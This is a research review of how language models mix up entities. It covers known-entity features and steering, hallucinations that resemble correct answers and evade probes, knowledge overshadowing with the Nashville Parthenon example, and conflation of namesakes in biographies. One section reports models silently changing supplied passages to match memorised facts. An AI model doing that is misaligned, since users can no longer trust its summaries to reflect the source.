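Models separate entities mainly by using context. Before the first layer of Llama 2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together, but by layer 8 they form separate groups. The smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, does much worse than the other models when the names vary, and scores little better than FastText. But it is older and was trained on far less text. Only Llama 2 was tested at two sizes, and going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised its scores by 0.01 and 0.02. Five models are too few to show much about scale, but these results show no sign of a large gain beyond 7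 billion parameters.

Llama 2 13B correctly identified entities somewhat more often when their representations were better separated, but the correlation was only 0.18. Sakata and colleagues tested this by patching the representation of a name into a question that asked the model which of two entities the name meant. The wrong option was always a close neighbour, such as San Francisco for San Diego. With the best layer, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, Llama 2 7B completed sentences such as "[X] was founded in" for organisations with several names. When an organisation's names were similar, 71% of the completions matched the most common completion, compared with 39% when the names were very different.

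These scores probably make models look better at avoiding mix-ups than they are. As Sakata and colleagues point out, the test can only detect a confusion if both entities are in the data. If a model gives the Nashville Parthenon almost the same representation as the temple in Athens, but the data mention only one of them, the score won't fall. The researchers also left out entities with fewer than five mentions, and before scoring they reduced each representation to 20 dimensions chosen to best separate labelled groups. A high score therefore shows that the representations contain the information needed to tell two entities apart, but not that the model uses it. A model could represent the two Parthenons very differently and still attach the same date to both.

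### The "known entity" signal

A model that has no date for the Nashville Parthenon could still avoid a mistake by answering "I don't know." Whether it does seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the name.

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of recognition in Gemma 2. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break a representation down into a few active features from a very large set, many of which have a clear meaning. The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while others were active on unknown or altered names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

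The researchers then artificially strengthened these features, a method called steering. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about each type of unknown entity, and it could make the model decline a question about a famous player. It also reduced how strongly the later attention heads attended to the name, so it interfered with the recall route. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model give a made-up answer about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

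A person counts as "known" here if the model knows two facts about them, but it may not know a third. Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, shows how this gap could produce an error. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known entities suppressed this group and the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name that sounds invented, the "can't answer" features stayed active and the model replied that it could find no record of him. After the researchers strengthened the known-entity features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

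The researchers then asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have switched off the "I don't know" response even though the model hadn't recalled a paper of his.

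The Karpathy example is a single case, and the researchers acknowledge that their account is incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. Their interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects.

Che and Li examined this last problem by testing the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. Strongly steering the "unknown" feature raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. But setting it to a high value within its normal range raised that share by only 1.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Che and Li also copied the feature's values from questions about unknown entities to matched questions about known ones. This reproduced about 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declined, an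 estimate that was also too uncertain to rule out zero. The feature can therefore change how often the model declines, but it probably isn't the main reason the model declines in ordinary use.

The signal may instead be spread across many features. Che and Li also tested the direction from the average representation of known entities to that of unknown ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving known entities to the "unknown" end of this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. Moving unknown entities to the "known" end is closer to what happened with Karpathy, because it makes an unknown name look familiar. This removed only 7% of the difference in Llama, but 61% in Gemma 2 2B. Recognition can therefore suppress "I don't know" in some models, while others seem to have additional mechanisms that produce that answer.

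*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) stresses that a model can register that an entity exists and still have no usable facts about it. The paper tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal representations, on telling real entities from invented ones in four models with 11 to 14 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.86 to 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen real entity higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the spelling of the name reached 0.79, so part of the signal may come from how the invented names are spelled.

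A model may also fail to act on a clear signal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated fake entities from real ones, but this direction made words that begin a refusal less likely and pushed the output towards fabrication. Asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model was already about to repeat the start of the invented name.

### Errors that take the same route as correct answers

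All of these signals concern the entity, not the answer. Cheang and colleagues tested directly whether a model's internal states differ when its answer is wrong. They gave 12,293 prompts to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and took the correct answers from the public database Wikidata.

They then used attention blocking to sort the wrong answers. For each prompt, they stopped the model from reading the person's name and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If blocking the name changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error an associated hallucination, because the answer depended heavily on what the model associates with that name.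 They called the other errors unassociated.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral 7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. The threshold for counting an error as associated is the average for correct answers, which is strict because many correct answers must fall below it. With a lower threshold, more of the errors would count as associated.

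An associated hallucination is also not necessarily a mix-up. A guess based only on the sound of a name still depends on the name, so it can end up in this group. The researchers didn't check whether the wrong father or birth date belonged to a related person, which they would have needed to do to show conflation.

Inside the network, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The subject's representation was about as strong in both cases, as measured by its length. For unassociated errors in Llama, it was up to 5% weaker in the middle layers. Attention also carried about as much information from the name to the last position for associated errors as for correct answers. Corrupting the representation of the subject or of the last position had a similar effect on both. These two tests are useful because the researchers had not used them to sort the errors.

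The representations of unassociated errors, by contrast, resembled one another. By layer 25 of Llama, the cosine similarity between the last-position representations of two such errors averaged about 0.5, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. For correct answers and associated errors it was about 0.2. When the model adds little information about a person, the representation stays close to what the prompt's shared wording produces. The more information it adds, the more the representations differ from person to person, whether or not the answer is right.

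This makes associated errors hard to detect. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the person's popularity on Wikipedia. The results for Llama, as AUROC, were:

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
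| Representation of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Representation at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Here the AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random correct one. At a moderate threshold, the best probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. With associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed did little better, with an AUROC of 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated errors.

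Part of this gap follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. Unassociated errors are defined as those that depend less on the name, so a probe that measures this dependence should find them easily. But a person's popularity shows the same gap, and it comes from outside the model. The probes also did better than chance on associated errors, so the representations contain some sign that the answer is wrong, though it is too weak to rely on.

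A detector's overall score can hide this weakness. Llama makes five times as many unassociated errors as associated ones, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones would score 0.89 on all of them together. Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature in the older Gemma 2B whose activity separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.73, but they didn't divide the errors by kind, so it isn't clear which kinds the feature detects.

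Training a model to decline ran into the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 correct answers, which they left unchanged. The model then declined 82% of new questions on which it had previously made an unassociated error. It declined 28% of those with an associated error and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it refused no more often where it had made an associated error than where it had been right. When the researchers trained on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions of that kind, so what it learned mostly applied to the people in the training examples.

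*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) measured how often Minerva-7B had a correct internal signal but gave an answer that did not reflect it. The rate was highest for false attributions (0.80) and confusions between entities (0.67). If this holds more widely, some mix-ups leave a trace that a better detector could use. But the study used questions designed to mislead, and a model may represent a false statement in a prompt differently from a false belief learned in training.

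### Would a larger model make more of these errors?

Associated hallucinations are mainly a problem with well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the people in their prompts into three groups by Wikipedia page views. For Llama, the least and most popular groups came out as follows:

| Group | Correct | Associated | Unassociated | Associated share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
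| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

The last column divides the associated errors by all errors, which gives 1 in 95 for the least popular people and 14 in 48 for the most popular. The model makes half as many mistakes about the most popular people, but a much larger share of them are the kind that detectors miss. These mistakes also rise in number, from 1 to 14 in every 100 questions.

A larger model might follow the same pattern, but this is a hypothesis, because Cheang and colleagues tested only two models of nearly the same size. A larger model has learned about more people, so it should handle some obscure people much as an 8B model handles famous ones. Smith and colleagues' equation for scholarly references gives this some support, because in it a larger model and a more common topic raise quality in the same way. If a larger model handled the least popular group exactly as Llama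 handles the most popular one, errors on that group would fall from 95 to 48 per 100 questions, but associated errors would rise from 1 to 14.

The opposite may be true for famous subjects. A model that associates Obama with Chicago but hasn't learned his birthplace is likely to answer "Chicago" when asked where he was born, a mistake it can avoid once it has learned that he was born in Honolulu. Such errors about a person should therefore be rare when a model has learned nothing about that person, become more common as it learns a little, and decline once it has learned most of the facts people ask about. Whether a larger model makes more of these errors overall would then depend on how many of the questions concern people it has learned only some of these facts about.

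To test this, researchers could give the same questions to several sizes of one model family and sort the errors as Cheang and colleagues did. They would need the same threshold for every size. The original threshold is the average for each model's correct answers, so it would shift from one size to the next, and that alone could change the share of associated errors.

The closest existing test is *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), which used controlled experiments to study hallucinations caused by misleading correlations in the training data. Models often made these errors with high confidence. The errors were hard to detect with probes on the models' internal states, and they persisted in larger models and after training the models to refuse. This supports the part of the hypothesis that greater size won't remove such errors, but it doesn't establish that they become a larger share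 of the remaining errors.

Results from a wider range of model sizes partly conflict with this. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared hallucination detectors on twelve models. On the HaluBench questions, model size made no difference to how well the best probe worked. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the probe's AUROC was 0.59 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.81 for Qwen2.5 72B. Wrong answers to such questions often come from things people write, so they should resemble associated errors, yet they were easier to detect in the larger model. However, the two models come from different developers, and *PARALLAX* did not sort errors by whether they depended on the subject. It also reports that a probe trained on answers supplied to a model, rather than answers the model wrote, can give misleading results in actual use.

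## When facts about a famous original are given for its replica

"What is the Parthenon in Nashville made of?" and "What is the Parthenon in Athens made of?" differ by one word but have different answers. According to the Nashville Parthenon's website, the Greeks built the original from Pentelic marble between 447 and 438 BC, while Nashville built its replica from brick, stone, reinforced concrete and cast concrete between 1921 and 1931. A model that answers "marble" for Nashville has mixed up the two buildings.

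The Nashville copy is full-scale and has the same number of columns as the Parthenon in Athens, so asking how many there are can't show whether a model has mixed up the two. "When was it built?" has two defensible answers, 1897 and 1931, because Nashville first built a Parthenon of plaster, wood and brick for an exhibition in 1897, then replaced it with the concrete one, finished in 1931 on the same foundations.

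Text about the replica may also mention the original's material. The website describes the two materials in consecutive sentences. According to SAH Archipedia, an online encyclopedia of American architecture, the architect chose a reddish-yellow concrete to imitate the iron-stained marble in Athens. In passages like these, "Nashville", "Parthenon" and "marble" appear close together, although only the original is made of marble.

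### Shared words and distinguishing words

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* proposes that when two facts share most of their wording, the more common one can suppress the other. It splits each training statement into tokens that both facts share, tokens that distinguish them, and an answer. The other terms follow from this split:

| Term | Definition | In the Parthenon example |
|---|---|---|
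| Relative popularity, P | Training statements of the popular fact ÷ those of the less popular fact | Statements that the Athens temple is marble ÷ statements that the Nashville one is concrete |
| Relative length, L | (Shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) ÷ distinguishing tokens | (7 + 1) ÷ 1 = 8 |
| Recall rate, RR | How often the model gives the popular answer to the popular question | "Marble" for Athens |
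| Hallucination rate, HR | How often the model gives the popular answer to the less popular question | "Marble" for Nashville |
| Relative hallucination rate, R | HR ÷ RR | |

HR is narrower than the hallucination rate used elsewhere in this report, because it counts only one particular wrong answer.

The value of 8 for L counts each word as one token. "Nashville" is the only distinguishing word, and the other seven are shared. Asking about "the Parthenon in Nashville, Tennessee" gives two distinguishing words and lowers L to (7 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4.5. Adding eight shared words to the original question raises L to 16. The paper predicts more mix-ups as L rises, so a long question that mentions Nashville once should be more likely to cause a mix-up than a short one.

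When overshadowing is complete, the model makes the same prediction as it would from the shared words alone, as if "Nashville" were missing from the question. For the Parthenon, those words favour marble because writers who mean the temple in Athens usually don't name the city.

### What the experiments measured

Real training text expresses the same fact in too many ways to count reliably, so the researchers built their own statements from randomly chosen tokens. This also ensured that no model could know the answers beforehand. They trained models from scratch on these statements, using popularity ratios (P) of 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1, and values of L from 1 to 100. To test the effect of model size, they fixed P and L at 5 and compared models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

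R rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each variable. For size, the formula is:

R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

S is the number of parameters, and γ and S₀ are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters raises R by the same amount as going from 100 million to 1 billion. The formulas for P and L have the same form. None of these lines can continue indefinitely, because R would pass 1, which would mean the model gave the popular answer more often to the wrong question than to the right one.

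The researchers then fine-tuned models on invented facts written in ordinary English, covering dates, places, gender, negation, arithmetic and logic. They used the lines fitted to the random-token data to predict the new rates, with an average relative error of 8%. For example, predicting 54% when the actual rate is 50% would be an 8% error.

However, a popular fact in these experiments was a pattern covering several cases, rather than one case that appeared many times. In one example from the location task, five statements about different events all have the answer "Dubai", and a sixth has the answer "Istanbul". The equivalent for the Parthenon would be five marble Parthenons in different cities and a single concrete one. A model that answers "Dubai" for the sixth event has extended the pattern too far, but it hasn't necessarily confused that event with any of the others. The results are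 therefore more direct evidence that models tend to ignore distinguishing words than that they confuse a replica with its original.

The paper's examples from released models are closer to the Parthenon case. DeepSeek-V3 named "Kaplan" as the author of "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", a paper by Yi Tay and others. Kaplan was the lead author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but 50% when a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead". These individual examples show that such errors occur but don't show how often.

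### Do larger models overshadow more?

The paper concludes that they do, but the evidence from within a single model family is weak. The researchers compared five sizes of Pythia with Phi, GPT-J, Mistral and Llama models. All the models above 2.8 billion parameters came from families other than Pythia, so differences in design could look like an effect of size.

An earlier fine-tuning study by some of the same researchers gives figures for each model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, also used random-token statements, with four popularity ratios from 10:1 to 100:1. The table shows R as a percentage for seven of their nine models:

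| Model | At 10:1 | At 100:1 | Average of the four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 46.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia 410M | 57.4 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia 1B | 38.9 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 66.3 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 63.4 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 2.8B | 72.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.5 | 100.0 | 90.3 |

Within the Pythia family, the average barely changes from 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It rises by 4.8 points from the smallest model to the largest, which has 17.5 times as many parameters. Phi-2 is the same size as the largest Pythia but scores 6.6 points higher, so changing the family made more difference than the whole range of Pythia sizes. At a ratio of 100:1, the smallest Pythia overshadowed slightly more than the largest.

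The study's tests in ordinary English more clearly suggest that size matters. On questions about where an event took place, R at 10:1 was 30.4% for Pythia 410M and 51.2% for Llama 2 7B, but those models also come from different families. A test about celebrities compared two sizes of Llama 2, and the rate was 82.7% at 7 billion parameters and 86.1% at 13 billion.

Thirteen billion parameters is also small by 2026 standards. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, more than 120 times as many. Predicting its behaviour from these experiments would mean extrapolating an already uncertain trend far beyond the sizes tested.

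The theory in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* doesn't fill this gap, because it covers popularity and length but not size. It sets an upper limit on a model's error on the popular pattern, which includes the term √(log(1/δ)/2m), where m is the number of popular statements and δ is the probability that the limit fails. With δ at 0.05, this term falls from 0.55 for 5 statements to 0.12 for 100. The researchers argue that a model that has learned a pattern this well will also apply it where it doesn't belong. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the limit, which applies only to errors about the popular fact. They also hypothesize, without deriving it, that larger models merge rare facts into common ones because they compress information more efficiently.

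### The answer depends on when training stops

In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment within one model family, using Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They measured R after every pass through the training data. Larger models began to overshadow sooner but also recovered sooner. In many runs, R came close to 100% early in training and eventually fell to 0%.

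Their explanation is that training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its total error, and at first most of that error comes from the popular statements because there are more of them. The model therefore learns the pattern in those statements and applies it to the rare ones too. Once it has learned the popular statements, the rare ones account for much of the remaining error, so further training mainly corrects those.

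If this is right, whether the larger or smaller model has the higher R can depend on when in training they are compared. Early on, the larger model may already be overshadowing while the smaller one has yet to learn the popular pattern. Later, the larger model may have recovered while the smaller one is still making the mistake. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* reports that R rose with size even in models trained until they converged, which is hard to reconcile with R falling to zero.

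Released models train on far more varied text and see each rare fact repeated less often. In the smallest Pythia model, more training data made overshadowing start sooner and recovery take longer, because there were more rare statements to learn. Huang and colleagues suggest that the size and diversity of real training data prolong overshadowing in the same way. If so, a released model might know the Athens temple well but still be at an early stage of learning about the Nashville copy. The experiment can't confirm this, because its largest dataset had 26 million tokens and developers now train on trillions.

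Huang and colleagues also found that, as R fell, some attention heads began to focus strongly on the distinguishing token. In one model they examined closely, a head in layer 5 passed this information to the MLP in the same layer, where the correct answer overtook the popular one. This fits the recall process that Geva and colleagues traced, in which information about the subject has to reach the end of the prompt. For the replica, that information has to include "Nashville" as well as "Parthenon".

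### How overshadowing can rise while accuracy improves

A rising R doesn't mean that a larger model knows fewer rare facts. The measure ignores how often the model gets the rare fact right. In this invented example, R rises even though the larger model answers twice as many of the rare questions correctly:

| Result | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare question: correct answer | 20% | 40% |
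| Rare question: popular answer (HR) | 30% | 54% |
| Rare question: another wrong answer | 50% | 6% |
| Popular question: correct answer (RR) | 60% | 90% |
| R = HR ÷ RR | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The small model often gives an unrelated wrong answer because it hasn't learned either fact. The large model has learned more of both, so when it gets the rare fact wrong, it can give the popular one instead. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but mix-ups make up a larger share of its errors and occur on a larger share of questions. Dividing by RR corrects for only part of this change.

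Other evidence suggests that larger models learn more rare facts. Li cites Kandpal and colleagues, who found that accuracy on rare facts in the BLOOM family rose linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Smith and colleagues' equation and Hron and colleagues' experiments also suggest this. None of these results contradicts a rise in overshadowing, because they measure correct answers or all errors together, not how often a wrong answer belongs to a more common fact.

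Such mix-ups could also be hard to detect. If a model outputs "marble" for the replica because it associates marble with "Parthenon", the error would probably be an associated hallucination, the kind that Cheang and colleagues' probes mostly failed to separate from correct answers.

### Fame alone doesn't predict the mistake

The temple in Athens is far more famous than its copy, but fame may not cause the error. Hu and colleagues asked models to choose between two similar scientists, and scored each scientist's fame using the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia article. The wrong answer was the more famous scientist in 61.3% of the questions. All eight model configurations had lower error rates on these questions than on the rest, although a simple preference for famous names should have made the rates higher. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort was wrong 8.2% of the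 time when the wrong answer was the more famous scientist, and 13.5% of the time otherwise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low effort, the rates were 17.4% and 34.2%.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from particular associations, such as between a person and an award or institution, rather than from fame in general. The pattern could also arise because each question included a fact that ruled out the wrong scientist, and a model is more likely to know whether such a fact is true of someone famous. A question about the Nashville Parthenon gives the replica's location and asks for the missing fact, but it contains no similar clue. The model's greater knowledge of the Athens temple could therefore cause more errors than its greater knowledge of famous scientists did in this test.

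### Giving the distinguishing word more weight

If a model has learned that the replica is concrete but still gives "marble" a higher probability, changing how it chooses words might produce the right answer. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* proposes a method called CoDA, which does this without further training. CoDA is a form of contrastive decoding, in which a program compares two sets of next-word probabilities and favours words that are more probable in one than in the other.

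CoDA first removes words from the question one at a time to find one that the model may be ignoring. It then compares the model's predictions with and without that word. In an invented example:

| Next word | Probability with "Nashville" | Probability without it | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| Concrete | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.30 |

Ordinary decoding would choose "marble", which is more probable given the full question. CoDA chooses "concrete", because adding "Nashville" makes it ten times more probable. To avoid promoting irrelevant words, CoDA considers only words with at least 1% of the top word's probability. It has a separate scoring rule for words that pass this threshold only when the distinguishing word is present.

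The researchers tested CoDA on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and measured the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The table shows the three gains that the paper highlights:

| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a proverb with an unusual word, as instructed (MemoTrap) | Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 41.9% | 13.1 points |
| Using a document whose answer has been replaced (NQ-Swap) | Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 26.8% | 18.3 points |
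| Recalling less popular random-token statements | Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 points |

These are large improvements, but the models still got more than half of the answers wrong. CoDA also became less effective as P and L increased, so it helps least where overshadowing is strongest. On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, its effect on Llama 2 7B ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 2.2.

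The 2024 study tested an earlier version of the method and reported relative reductions in R of 11.2% to 39.4%. The smallest was for Llama 2 13B on the celebrity questions, where R fell from 86.1% to 76.4%. Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating the less popular condition in the prompt, which would mean writing "Nashville" twice. On the celebrity questions, this lowered R for Llama 2 13B to 80.8% but raised it slightly for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

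Contrastive decoding can't supply a fact that the model never learned. If adding "Nashville" to the question doesn't make "concrete" more probable, the method has nothing to amplify. It also needs access to the model's word probabilities, which users of ordinary chat services don't have.

### Replacing names in a supplied text

Supplying the facts is a simpler remedy. When Hu and colleagues gave models the profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. But this works only if a model follows the supplied facts even when they conflict with what it learned in training.

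Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, tested what happens when a passage conflicts with what a model has learned. (The lead author is Mingchen Li, not the Bojie Li who studied knowledge and model size.) They replaced names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia passages with wrong ones. For example, a passage might describe Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. They asked eight models to summarise or rephrase the passages, or to answer questions about them. If a model wrote "Chinese" instead of "US", its output was factually correct but misrepresented the passage.

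The researchers made the replacements in two ways. The "soft" method added random noise to the numbers that the language model BERT uses to represent an entity, then replaced the entity with the word in BERT's vocabulary closest to the result. This might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". The "hard" method used GPT-4o to choose a plausible substitute of the same type. A program counted an entity as corrected if the original appeared in the output and the replacement did not.

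Most replaced entities didn't appear in the summaries in either form, because summaries leave things out. The table therefore also gives corrections as a share of the entities that did appear, calculated from the paper's figures:

| Model | Soft: corrected | Soft: share of those mentioned | Hard: corrected | Hard: share of those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.88% | 6% | 1.52% | 5% |
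| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.84% | 13% | 1.51% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.78% | 20% | 1.86% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 19% | 1.51% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 32% | 2.11% | 10% |
| o1 | 3.88% | 25% | 1.91% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 41% | 3.54% | 14% |

Larger Llama models corrected more with soft replacements, and GPT-4o corrected about twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. The trend among the Llama models almost disappeared with hard replacements. The soft method reduces multi-word names to a single word, so it may produce odd substitutes that a capable model can identify as mistakes from the surrounding text. Part of the increase with size may therefore reflect better use of context rather than stronger reliance on memorised facts.

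The reasoning models don't follow the pattern either. OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, but o4-mini is presumably smaller than o1, yet it made about twice as many corrections. Li and colleagues conclude that the behaviour worsens with scale, but their results support this only for soft replacements within the Llama and GPT-4o families.

The difference between sizes was similar in the rephrasing task, which leaves less room for omission. With soft replacements, GPT-4o corrected 10.5% of entities and GPT-4o-mini 2.4%, while the Llama models went from 1.2% at 1 billion parameters to 5.4% at 8 billion. In GPT-4o's summaries, the correction rate was 11.8% for entities in the first quarter of a passage and 1.0% for those in the last quarter, possibly because Wikipedia articles put their most important facts first and summaries tend to keep those. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given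 text roughly halved their correction rates.

The same tendency could affect summaries of a true text about a replica. If a brochure for Nashville's replica describes the Parthenon as concrete, a model that strongly associates the name with marble might write "marble" in its summary. The study didn't test this, because all its replacements were false. A brochure would also normally mention Nashville many times, which should make the error less likely.

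### Remakes, cover versions and reissues

None of the studies cited here tests replicas, remakes, cover versions or reissues across model sizes, so the effect of size on these mistakes has to be inferred from overshadowing. Larger models probably get more facts about replicas right, because they remember more rare facts, but a larger share of their remaining errors probably consists of facts about the original. The evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the second.

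Overshadowing also predicts that the direction of the mistake depends on which version is more common in the training text, not on which came first. A model should be more likely to credit the 1998 remake of *Psycho* to Alfred Hitchcock, who directed the 1960 original, than to credit the original to Gus Van Sant, who directed the remake. The mistake could go the other way with a song like "I Will Always Love You". Whitney Houston's 1992 recording is probably better known than Dolly Parton's from 1974, so a model might give Houston's date for Parton's version.

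Some replicas should be especially easy to confuse with the original. Paris, Tennessee, has a 60-foot Eiffel Tower, and in a question about "the Eiffel Tower in Paris, Tennessee," only the word "Tennessee" rules out the tower in France.

Researchers could test this directly by asking several sizes of one model family about many such pairs, and also about copies that don't exist, such as a Parthenon in a city that never built one. If a model answers "marble" as often for the invented copies as for the Nashville replica, it is probably relying on the word "Parthenon" alone. If it answers "marble" less often for the Nashville replica than for the invented copies but still gets the material wrong, it has learned something about the replica but not its material.

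## People and things that share a name

The word "Nashville" in a question about the Parthenon rules out the temple in Athens, but the name Dick Hanley alone could refer to a swimmer or an American football figure. To write a biography of either man, a model has to work out which facts belong to which. In Chiang and Lee's example, Llama 2 combined facts about both, so its biography was false even though each statement was true of one of them.

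### Scoring a biography that mixes two people

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks a text into short "atomic" facts and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia:

FActScore = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

A is the list of facts, |A| is the number of facts in it, and C is Wikipedia. The sum runs over every fact a in the list, and 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, regardless of whom the supporting page is about.

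Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, adds two steps. It sorts the facts into groups, one for each person that a reader with no outside knowledge would think the text describes. It then finds the Wikipedia entity that best matches each group and checks the group against that entity's page alone:

D-FActScore = (1/|A|) × Σᵢ Σ 1[Cᵢ supports a]

Here Cᵢ is the page for group i, and the inner sum runs over the facts in that group.

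Suppose Wikipedia has pages on two men named Thomas Arlen, one a painter and the other a chemist, and a model writes, "Thomas Arlen was a painter. Born in Leith in 1902, he taught chemistry in Leeds and died in 1988."

| Fact | On the painter's page? | On the chemist's page? |
|---|---|---|
| Was a painter | Yes | No |
| Born in Leith | Yes | No |
| Born in 1902 | Yes | No |
| Taught chemistry in Leeds | No | Yes |
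| Died in 1988 | No | Yes |

Each of the five facts is supported by one of the two pages, so the FActScore is 100%. But a reader would think the text describes one man, so all five facts form a single group. The painter's page matches this group best and supports three of the facts, for a D-FActScore of 60%. If the text had introduced the chemist as a second Thomas Arlen, the facts would form two groups and both scores would be 100%.

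The difference between the scores, 40 points here, is the share of facts that are true only of a namesake, so it measures conflation directly.

### A small gain from 13 to 70 billion parameters

Chiang and Lee built a test set called AmbigBio from 500 names on Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the entities that share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 entities on average. For each name, a search program retrieved five 100-word passages, and the models had to write a biography using only those passages, which covered about 2.2 people of that name on average. The test therefore measures how well a model reads supplied text rather than what it learned in training.

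The models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Difference | People in each text | People a reader would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 90.0 | 87.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.6 | 86.0 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 94.2 | 88.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 94.8 | 86.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 96.7 | 95.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

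The 70B version of Llama 2 scored only 0.4 points higher than the 13B version. It covered more people per text but separated them no better. In both models' biographies, a reader would notice about 0.5 fewer people than the text covered. Post-training made more difference than size. Tulu, which is also built on Llama 2 13B, scored 2.5 points higher than Meta's own chat version.

The effect of model size depended on the two worked examples in the prompts. The scores above come from prompts whose examples used shared names. When the examples used unshared names, Llama 2 13B scored 83.2 and Llama 2 70B scored 85.6, so the larger model's lead grew to 2.4 points.

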